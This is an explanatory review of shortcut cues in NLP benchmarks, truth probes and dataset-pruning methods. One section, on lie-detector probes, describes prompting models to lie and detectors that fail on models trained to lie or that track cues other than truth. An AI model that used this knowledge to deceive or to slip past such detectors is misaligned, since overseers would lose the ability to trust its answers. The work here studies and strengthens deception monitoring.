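For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it doesn't. A program filled in each template 1,000 times, for 30,000 items in total. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense together in any combination, so that a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd. HANS combines neutral and contradiction into a single label, "non-entailment", because the line between them is often unclear in these sentences.

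The four models tested, including BERT, were trained on MultiNLI. All four were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT had scored 84% on MultiNLI but got 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, as in the first row of the table. It did better on some other pairs, scoring 39% on those like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

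These scores are much better evidence that a model follows the shortcut than a gap between easy and hard items would be. If the sentences were merely difficult, the model's score would move toward 50%. A score near zero means that it keeps choosing the answer the rule predicts. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI but did not show this tendency, answering 75% of the entailed items and 77% of the others correctly.

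To test whether the models or the training data caused the errors, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from the same templates to MultiNLI's training data, increasing it by about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could evidently learn to handle such sentences, but little in the original MultiNLI data required it to.

BERT didn't always learn the general lesson, though. In another version of the experiment, the added items included passive sentences that don't entail the hypothesis but none that do. BERT then got 0% on passive sentences that do entail it, probably because it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

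The 2019 result still holds for models of this type. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MultiNLI in the ordinary way for their 2026 study, and it scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on HANS's non-entailed items for the first rule. The HANS score varied by 9.8 points either way, so one training run isn't enough to judge a model. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), models trained on MultiNLI answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS's items. Half the items are non-entailed, so these models got at most about 11% of that half right.

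The same study also gave some models a formal representation of each sentence's meaning along with the text. These models labeled even high-overlap pairs as non-entailment and did no better on HANS overall. A good score on the non-entailed half may therefore only mean that a model has a different bias, so both halves need reporting. None of these results covers large language models that are given the same pairs in a prompt, without training on MultiNLI.

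### Small edits that change the answer

HANS only tests for cues that someone already suspects, whereas a contrast set can be built without suspecting a particular cue. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test-set items, usually changing the correct label. One item in Perspectrum, a dataset about arguments, gives the claim that school uniforms should be worn by students. It asks whether the statement that uniforms emphasise economic divisions is for or against that claim. The answer is "against", but changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim makes it "for". A model that relies on the unchanged wording will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong.

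The researchers edited items from ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. These are the results (in percent) for the three datasets closest to entailment and truth-labelling:

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspectrum | does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
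| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

Consistency isn't comparable between datasets, because the sets differ in size. BoolQ has almost five edited versions per original and Perspectrum only one.

To check whether the edited items were harder, the researchers answered some that somebody else had edited. On Perspectrum their accuracy was 91.5% before the edits and 90.3% after, so the model's slightly larger drop there probably isn't due to difficulty. They didn't run this check on BoolQ or NLVR2, so we can be less sure that difficulty doesn't explain the drops on those two.

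An expert needs one to three minutes per edit for most datasets, so 1,000 edited items take roughly a working week. The researchers advise against choosing edits because a current model gets them wrong, since the set would then reflect that model's quirks. They also stress that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A low score shows that the model misses distinctions it should make, but a model with a high score might still fail on edits nobody wrote. Unlike HANS, a contrast set doesn't reveal which cue the model followed.

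### Making the claim useless on its own

Schuster and colleagues combined both ideas in their symmetric test set for FEVER. It consists of groups of four claim-evidence pairs, in which neither the claim nor the evidence alone predicts the label.

One group starts from a FEVER claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. The evidence is a sentence about his 13 seasons with the team, so the label is Refuted. The researchers then wrote a new claim and new evidence that also have the label Refuted, but with the facts reversed. The new claim is that Johnson played for the Lakers, and the new evidence is that he only ever played for the Giants. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs:

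| | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons" | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team" |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers"** | Refuted | Supported |
| **Claim: "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers"** | Supported | Refuted |

In FEVER itself, "did not" is a strong cue for Refuted. Here the claim that contains it appears twice, once with each label. The same is true of every claim in the test set. If k different claims contain a word w, they form 2k pairs, and exactly k of those are refuted:

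p(Refuted | w) = k / 2k = 0.5

The same calculation works for a phrase, the claim's length, or any other feature of the claim alone. It works for the evidence too, since each piece of evidence also appears once with each label. A classifier that sees only the claim or only the evidence therefore gets exactly half of the pairs right.

The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 original pairs. NSMN, the leading system in the FEVER competition, had labelled all the originals correctly, so its errors on the new pairs can't be explained by the originals being too hard for it. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time.

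NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted development pairs to 58.7% on the generated pairs. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and ESIM from 80.8% to 55.9%. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%. All three models had the evidence when they did well on FEVER, but they lost much of that accuracy on pairs that required them to use it.

Wording cues may not explain the whole drop. Some of the new evidence contradicts real-world facts, such as that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, among other text, so it may have ignored the evidence and answered from facts it learned in training. It would then also have failed to check the claim against the evidence, but for a different reason than relying on the words "did not".

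The design also allows some shortcuts. In the Johnson group, a model could answer "Supported" whenever both texts contain a negation or neither does, and "Refuted" otherwise. It would get all four pairs right without knowing who played for whom. Like Feng and colleagues' pairs of code words, this cue depends on the two texts together, so balancing each text separately can't remove it.

### Answering without the question

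For large language models, it is less clear what a good score on partial input means. Suppose a model is given four options, "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can", without the question. It may pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it may infer that the question was probably about recycling and pick the soda can for that reason, which requires some of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

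Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried to find out which of these models do. They gave four language models only the options from ARC (school science questions), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat the majority baseline. The best result was 58.5%, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag. These models are now old, but the researchers' method for comparing explanations is still useful. They tested three:

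1. **The model memorised the test.** They showed each question with four copies of the correct answer, or with no options, and asked for the letter of the right one. Only a model that had seen the item before could know it. The models barely beat the baseline once.
2. **The right option looks right by itself.** They showed the options one at a time and had the model call each true or false. If it called k options true and the right one was among them, it scored 1/k. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than with all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options.
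3. **The model guesses the question.** They had the model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU this worked about as well as answering directly, and a random question in place of the guessed one usually lowered the score.

They then read 50 of Llama 2's correct ARC answers from the third test. In 18 of them, the question the model guessed had the same meaning as the original. When the model chose a wrong answer, its guessed question never matched the original. Guessing the question can therefore explain only some of the model's success, and shortcuts may account for much of the rest.

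Newer models can still often pick the right answer without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, a study of 12 models, GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC this way. The researchers also read 180 reasoning traces, the text in which a model works toward its answer, from three of the models. In some traces, the model used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but this was more common when the answer was wrong. In others, the model recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, the guess matched the original in 83% of the traces with correct answers and 9% of those with wrong answers.

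A trace may not show how a model chose its answer, so the researchers treat the traces as soft evidence. The traces did pass some basic checks. For example, GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from the trace more than 90% of the time, and the traces mentioned cues that the researchers had planted.

Editing the item gives firmer evidence. In one ARC question, the task is to choose which of four objects best demonstrates an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. With the engine replaced by a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the bottle. This is only one item, but the same edit could be made to many.

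*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) makes this distinction automatically. Three strong models answer each item from the options alone, then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer and their guessed question doesn't match the original. GPT-5 judges whether the questions match, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation sample.

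The models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA items without the question, but BenchMarker reports shortcuts in only 6%. It is right not to count every such success as a flaw, but 6% is probably too low, because a model can guess the question and still use a shortcut. For example, the answer "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot" practically repeats its question. A model could pick it for the word "nothing" and then easily write a matching question.

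HellaSwag has the opposite problem, since an ending reveals much less about the passage before it. BenchMarker reports shortcuts in 31% of HellaSwag items and 34% of items in GoldenSwag, its filtered version. BenchMarker's criterion partly measures how easily the options reveal the question, so its figures are more useful for comparing versions of one benchmark than different benchmarks.

The researchers also checked whether the reported shortcuts affect ordinary scores, where the models see the question. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 77% both on the items with shortcuts and on the rest. On TruthfulQA they did much worse on the items with shortcuts, 60% against 78%. Removing those items didn't change the ranking of the ten models. These results give no sign that the models benefit from the shortcuts when they can read the question. But as with the earlier comparison of easy and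 hard items, the two groups may differ in difficulty.

### Entailment pairs with words missing

The most recent evidence on entailment comes from deleting words from both texts in a pair. Without its nouns, a pair often contains too little information to determine the label, so a model that relies on meaning should lose most of its accuracy. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measures how much of its above-chance accuracy a model keeps. If a model scores 90% on whole pairs and 60% without the nouns, and chance is 33.3%, it keeps 26.7 of 56.7 points, or 47%.

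Models that answered directly, without reasoning first, kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. One explanation is that they had memorised MultiNLI, which has been public since 2017. To test this, the researchers used 368 items that no model could have seen, some in MultiNLI's style and some without its cues. All eight language models in this test kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the function words (grammatical words like "to" and "for"), which suggests the models were responding to cues in the wording.

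This is good evidence that recent models can still use such cues, even on new items, but it doesn't show how much they use them on complete pairs. A model may rely on a cue only when it has little other information. It is also unclear which cues matter. If the models relied on the hypothesis, their accuracy with missing words should fall least on items that can be solved from the hypothesis alone. Models that the researchers accessed through an online service showed no such effect on MultiNLI. The researchers suggest that word overlap, the cue behind HANS, may be the reason. They also leave open whether reasoning models in general behave the same way.

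## What truth detectors learn from labels with shortcuts

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers hope to use these probes to catch false answers that the model gives confidently. But like other classifiers, a probe learns from labelled statements, so it can also learn their shortcuts.

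### How a truth probe works

A language model splits a text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so researchers usually read the last token's vector, which can reflect the whole statement.

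Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, build a probe in these steps:

1. Collect labelled statements, such as 1,594 sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false.
2. Run each statement through the model and save the last token's vector, h, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract μ, the average vector of the training statements.
4. Fit a logistic regression to 70% of the statements: p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−w·(h − μ)).
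5. Measure the AUC on the other 30%.

Training sets only the weights w, one for each number in the vector, and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers call w the "truth direction" because the further a statement's vector lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones to test whether a probe with thousands of weights could find a pattern in anything. Their four types of probe then had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the real model. The information the probes use therefore comes from the language model's training, but it need not be about truth.

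Step 4 favors any direction that separates the two labels. If the true statements in the training data are longer, more often negated or more familiar to the model, a direction that tracks one of those properties will also lower the training error.

The labels also record what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Its label is "false", but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for judging it. The paper therefore trains probes with a third label, "neither", on sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a two-label probe would have to classify as true or false.

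### Statements containing "not"

Early tests showed that a truth detector can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network trained on simple statements about cities, animals and other topics. Using activations from LLaMA 30b, the probe labelled 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, although it was trained only on other topics. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

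Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probe had probably learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in the training statements.

A probe may learn whether the two things named in a sentence belong together, rather than whether the sentence is true. "Paris" and "France" belong together, but "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't distinguish this feature from truth.

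*Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, separates the two. In a simplified version of their account, the difference between true and false statements has a general part, g, which is the same for all statements, and a polarity part, q, which reverses when the sentence is negated. True affirmative statements lie at g + q and true negated ones at g − q, with the false ones on the opposite side. A simple probe trained on affirmative statements uses w = g + q. Its score for a true negated statement is then

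(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If the general part is larger, the probe works on negations too. If the polarity part is larger, it ranks them backwards.

Poulis and colleagues found both outcomes in different layers of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on affirmative sentences about cities and tested it on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the probe was almost perfect on new affirmative sentences but had an AUC near 0 on negations, so it almost always ranked false negations above true ones. In the middle layers, it handled both. The polarity and general parts shifted along with the probe's performance. At layer 7, the polarity part explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general part about 10%. At layer 12 they were about equal, and by the middle layers the general part explained more.

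Bao and colleagues had earlier blamed the failure on weaker language models. They also trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, for six topics. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success and used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two parts about equal in the instruction-tuned version. Probes on a deeper layer might have succeeded on more topics.

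Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead blame the trained probe. When they both trained and tested a probe on negated statements, negation didn't hurt its performance. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can separate true from false negated statements along g − q while a probe trained on affirmative statements uses g + q. Anyone training a probe should therefore include both affirmative and negated statements, check that negation doesn't predict the label, and compare several layers.

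### Unfamiliar wording

Haller and colleagues' main experiment concerned text unlike the model's training data. They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token. If the model assigned every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20.

Researchers added typos and stray punctuation to statements, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the probes had already seen text of that kind. On the original statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as changes to spelling, punctuation and word order raised the statements' perplexity. This decline appeared across four datasets and four families of models, and it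 was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B.

Translation doesn't fit this pattern, because it barely changed perplexity but lowered the AUC more than the other changes did. Familiarity, as measured by perplexity, therefore doesn't fully explain the drops in AUC. The alterations are also artificial, and heavy typos may make a statement hard for anyone to understand.

Unfamiliar wording differs from a shortcut because it need not be associated with either label. But it can cause a probe's score on tidy benchmark sentences to overstate how well the probe works on other text. Nearby text can also change a probe's output. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that this often happens when a premise is placed before a statement, even when the premise should have no effect on whether the statement is true.

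### Setting truth against other cues

A probe meant to detect lies has more possible shortcuts. Researchers often produce the lies by telling a model to lie, so the probe may learn to recognise the instruction instead. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions, for this and other problems in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026).

The researchers asked three language models 1,486 factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an assistant. Most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well, but they could have done so from the prompt alone, since every false answer followed a role-play prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after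 the same role-play prompt and ran the probes again.

They also built three tests in which a suspected cue always points to the false answer:

| Cue | What the prompt contains | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | a game that rewards false answers, with mostly false answers so far; is 11 prime? | Yes | No |
| Persona belief | Nora privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the reply may disagree; what is 7 × 6? | 42 | 13 |
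| Compliance | an order to answer in square brackets; what is 7 + 6? | (13) | [11] |

The next table gives AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for three of the earlier probes and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained. The "Did you lie?" probe comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) and reads the activations while the model answers that follow-up question.

| What the probe trained on | Own prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
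|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple statements plus forced-opposite questions (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39. They ranked a wrong answer in the right brackets above a correct answer in the wrong ones. As with HANS, scores this far below chance point to a shortcut. The remaining probe scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief.

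To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions where obeying the prompt gives the wrong answer. For example, the prompt instructs the model to answer "No" to everything, but the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, so "Yes" is labeled "true". The false answer is also far more likely in these questions, so neither likelihood nor compliance can predict the label.

Perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising after that training. The role-play result is more informative because the training data contained no role-play characters. Adding the forced-opposite questions raised the role-play AUC from 0.885 to about 0.976, and the gain was almost the same whether the questions covered a new topic or only topics already in the data.

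Other cues probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three cue tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt. Using a different method, Cooney found a similar weakness in detectors that read activations or answer probabilities. These detectors generally did better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but their scores dropped sharply on 13 models trained to lie.

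### Training on TruthfulQA with and without its cues

Namjoo and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA's labels pick up its wording cues. They ran the answers through nine mostly small language models and fitted a logistic regression classifier to each model's activations. They trained each classifier on all 790 pairs and on a cleaned subset of 476, which left out the pairs whose wording most strongly gave away the correct answer. They also trained it on ten random subsets of the same size, because a smaller training set could change the results by itself.

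The classifiers were tested on two new sets of 131 pairs each. In the surface-flipped set, the false answer is worded like a typical true one. The false answer opens with a negation, contains one hedge and is 4 to 10 words longer than the true answer, which is a short, plain statement. For a question about juice cleanses, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets." The false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice" and adds that the liver often can't cope alone.

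The natural set contains ordinary factual questions, with no yes/no questions or deliberate misconceptions. Its instructions were to write a true and a false answer without thinking about negation, hedging or length. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets, GPT-5.4 checked the answers, and the researchers verified every pair against sources.

A classifier gets a pair right if it scores the true answer higher, so random guessing gets 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the random subsets averaged. The p-values compare training on the full data with training on the cleaned data.

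| Source of the activations | Flipped: full | Flipped: random | Flipped: cleaned | p | Natural: full | Natural: cleaned | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 24.2 | 45.0 | <0.001 | 63.4 | 61.1 | 0.690 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | <0.001 | 64.1 | 61.8 | 0.678 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 34.7 | 45.8 | 0.008 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 0.430 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 0.110 |
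| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 0.210 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 1.000 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 33.2 | 58.0 | <0.001 | 61.1 | 67.2 | 0.169 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 45.6 | 73.3 | 0.011 | 53.4 | 48.1 | 0.337 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 44.4 | 63.4 | 0.286 | 66.4 | 63.4 | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 0.845 | 61.1 | 58.8 | 0.690 |
| None (six surface features only) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 59.5 | 67.9 | 0.007 |

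With Llama-3.2-3B's activations, the classifier trained on the full data chose the false answer in 96 of the 131 flipped pairs, which is strong evidence that it had learned the wording cues. When trained on the cleaned data, it chose the true answer in 59 pairs instead of 35. Training on the random subsets didn't produce this improvement, so it came from which pairs the researchers removed.

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. If the training data made no difference, each classifier should be right on about half of those pairs. Eight of the nine classifiers did better on the flipped set after training on the cleaned data, and five of these improvements have p-values below 0.05. Three of the five (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM2 and Phi-3.5-mini) remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. Some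 of the other classifiers barely changed, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell slightly.

With 131 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a score near 50% is about 8.6 points either way, so Llama-3.2-3B's 45.0% is consistent with guessing. Cleaning stopped the classifier from consistently choosing the wrong answer, but this result is no evidence that it had learned to recognise the right one.

On the natural set, accuracy fell for seven of the nine models, though none of the changes was statistically significant. Average accuracy was 62.9% with the full data, 61.4% with the random subsets, and 60.6% with the cleaned data, so most of the drop could come from having fewer training pairs. The test is too small to rule out a modest gain or loss from cleaning.

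The six-feature classifier's results, in the last row of the table, are a reason for caution about both test sets. It got every pair in the flipped set wrong, even after training on the cleaned data. Cleaning probably weakened the wording cues without reversing them, and even a weak preference for the wrong wording is enough to pick the wrong answer from a pair. On the natural set, it got 67.9% right, more than any of the nine language-model classifiers trained on the cleaned data. The natural pairs must therefore contain wording cues of their own, so accuracy around 60% on them is poor evidence that a classifier detects truth.

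The flipped set is also a favourable test of the cleaning, because the researchers designed it around the same surface features they had used to choose which pairs to remove. It can't show whether the classifiers use other cues, or how much cleaning would help on ordinary text, where false answers seldom combine an opening negation, a hedge and several extra words.

The choice of layer may matter too. All nine classifiers used the final layer, and six of them averaged its numbers over the whole text. Namjoo and colleagues didn't try the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues found that truth separates from negation there, so a probe on those layers might rely less on TruthfulQA's cues even if the dataset isn't cleaned.

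## Repairing a dataset by pruning, reweighting, rewriting or pairing

The cleaned 476-pair version of TruthfulQA came from pruning, or deleting the items that contribute most to a shortcut. Other repairs keep every item. They change how much each item counts, edit the text, add items in which the cue goes with the opposite answer, or stop showing answer options.

### Pruning whatever a simple classifier can predict

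AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", needs no list of suspected cues. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of commonsense problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then tested it on SNLI and other datasets. It works like this:

1. Train a strong model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the data (a tenth for SNLI), and set that part aside for good.
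2. Run the remaining items through the model and save its embedding of each one, a list of numbers that represents the whole item.
3. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on the embeddings in one part and have it label the other part.
4. Score each item by how often the classifiers that hadn't trained on it got it right. An item with 57 correct predictions out of 60 scores 0.95.
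5. Delete a batch of the highest-scoring items, sparing any below a chosen threshold, and go back to step 3.
6. Stop when too few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

On SNLI, this cut the training data from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a random subset of the same size for comparison.

| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | AFLite's 92,000 |
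|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The random subset shows that the smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's drop. Repeating the filtering also matters. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of pairs in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%.

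People also did worse on the filtered data, which points to AFLite's main weakness. The embeddings represent both sentences, so a classifier may predict an item correctly because of a cue or because the item is easy. AFLite deletes the item either way, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. Ambiguous and mislabelled items are hard to predict, so they tend to stay in the dataset. Some cues also remain, because a model given only the hypothesis still scores 48.5%, well above chance if the three labels are still about equally common.

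A milder filter that kept 182,000 pairs produced better training data in some respects. On HANS's non-entailed pairs, where word overlap misleads, RoBERTa scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% for the three rules after training on the filtered data, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. It scored lower still after training on a random subset the same size as the filtered set. On most of the other tests, the filtered and full data gave similar results.

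Gardner and colleagues examined a different filter, which keeps the SNLI examples that are ambiguous to a model during training. In those examples, far fewer words were significantly linked to a label than in a random sample of the same size. But they find it unsatisfying to delete a whole example because of one word. If nearly every sentence with "nobody" is a contradiction, a filter may remove almost all of them, so a model trained on the rest learns nothing about "nobody".

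*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) adapts AFLite to evaluation data by training the classifiers on the training set and scoring the evaluation items as well. The pruned test set may be unfair to some models, because one model's embeddings determine which items stay. Le Bras and colleagues' results on SNLI hint at this. RoBERTa beat BERT by 9.6 points on data filtered with BERT's embeddings, but by only 5.6 points on data filtered with RoBERTa's.

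### Pruning for chosen features

Audit-Prune, the method Namjoo and colleagues used on TruthfulQA, only targets cues that someone has named in advance, in this case the six features from their audit. It scores each pair i by how much the pair contributes to the overall pattern:

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}|, summed over the features f for which Δz_{i,f} and Δz̄_f have the same sign

Here Δz_{i,f} is the true answer's value for feature f minus the false answer's, divided by the feature's standard deviation. Δz̄_f is the average of Δz_{i,f} over all pairs, and β_f is the feature's weight in the logistic regression.

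An invented pair of answers addresses whether it is dangerous to swim after lunch. The true answer is "No, swimming after lunch does not cause problems", and the false one is "Yes, swimming after lunch often gives people very bad cramps". The two have the same average word length and word variety, so only four features matter. The standard deviations and weights below are illustrative round numbers, but the signs of the average gaps come from TruthfulQA.

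| Feature | True | False | Standard deviation | Δz for this pair | Average gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading negation | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | positive | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Negation count | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | positive | 0.7 | 2.80 |
| Hedging rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −5.0 | positive | 0.1 | 0 |
| Word count | 8 | 10 | 4 | −0.5 | positive | 0.1 | 0 |

The score is 0.25 + 2.80 = 3.05, nearly all of it from the negation count. The false answer is longer and contains a hedge, which goes against TruthfulQA's usual pattern, but the formula doesn't lower the score for that. If the false answer had contained the two negations instead, they would have added nothing to the score and the pair would probably have stayed in the dataset.

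The full procedure is:

1. Fit the logistic regression to all the pairs and measure its AUC with grouped cross-validation.
2. If the AUC is above the threshold, here 0.53, score every pair and delete the one with the highest score.
3. Recompute the standard deviations, average gaps and weights from the remaining pairs, measure the AUC again, and repeat step 2 until it reaches the threshold.
4. Go through the deleted pairs in order and put back each one that doesn't push the AUC above the threshold. Repeat until no more fit.

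Refitting matters because deleting pairs changes the cues. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and deleted them in the resulting order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. With refitting, it fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and 476 of the 790 pairs remained, including 89 that step 4 had restored.

They also ran AFLite on the same answers. With 476 pairs left, the six features still had an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.715 for random subsets of that size. This is expected, since AFLite doesn't target those six features. The comparison doesn't show which method leaves fewer shortcuts of other kinds.

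A pruned benchmark should still rank models usefully. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on the full and pruned versions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Rankings on 50 random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full version, and 8% of the subsets had a lower correlation than the pruned version. Pruning therefore changed the ranking little more than random deletion might have. Some of the change could be an improvement, if certain models had benefited from the cues. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to stronger ones.

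The algorithm deleted pairs until the AUC fell below 0.53, then restored pairs as long as it stayed below that threshold, so a final value just under 0.53 was practically guaranteed. The reported 0.528 is therefore not an independent estimate of how well the wording still predicts the label, and Namjoo and colleagues mark it as a post-selection estimate. Repeating the cross-validation with a new division into folds would be a simple way to check whether the search had overfit to the original folds.

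After pruning, features outside the six may still reveal the answer. Training a language model on the remaining answers alone, as Chandak and colleagues did with the unpruned version, would be a much harder test of the pruning.

The search isn't optimal either. It kept 536 pairs with a threshold of 0.56 but only 497 with the looser threshold of 0.57, although the 536 pairs would also have met the looser threshold. Anyone using Audit-Prune should therefore try several thresholds.

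### Pruning by stress-test score

Brown and colleagues based a pruning method, called iterative bias pruning, on their stress test, in which a model trains on some of the test questions and answers the rest without the images. Each round scores the remaining questions and deletes a batch of the highest-scoring ones. Pruning stops after a set number of deletions or when no score is above a threshold. The designer can also rank questions by how much the training raised their scores, which keeps those that a model could already answer from general knowledge.

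Hand-written filters, rather than this loop, produced VSI-Bench-Debiased, the released version of VSI-Bench. The filters used statistics about the answers. For instance, they removed size questions where the object was close to the average size for its category. Altogether they removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions, or 54%.

Brown and colleagues tested the result on a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 questions built from the benchmark's templates.

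| | Full benchmark | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Score with video | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Score without video | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Difference | 12.4 | 16.7 |

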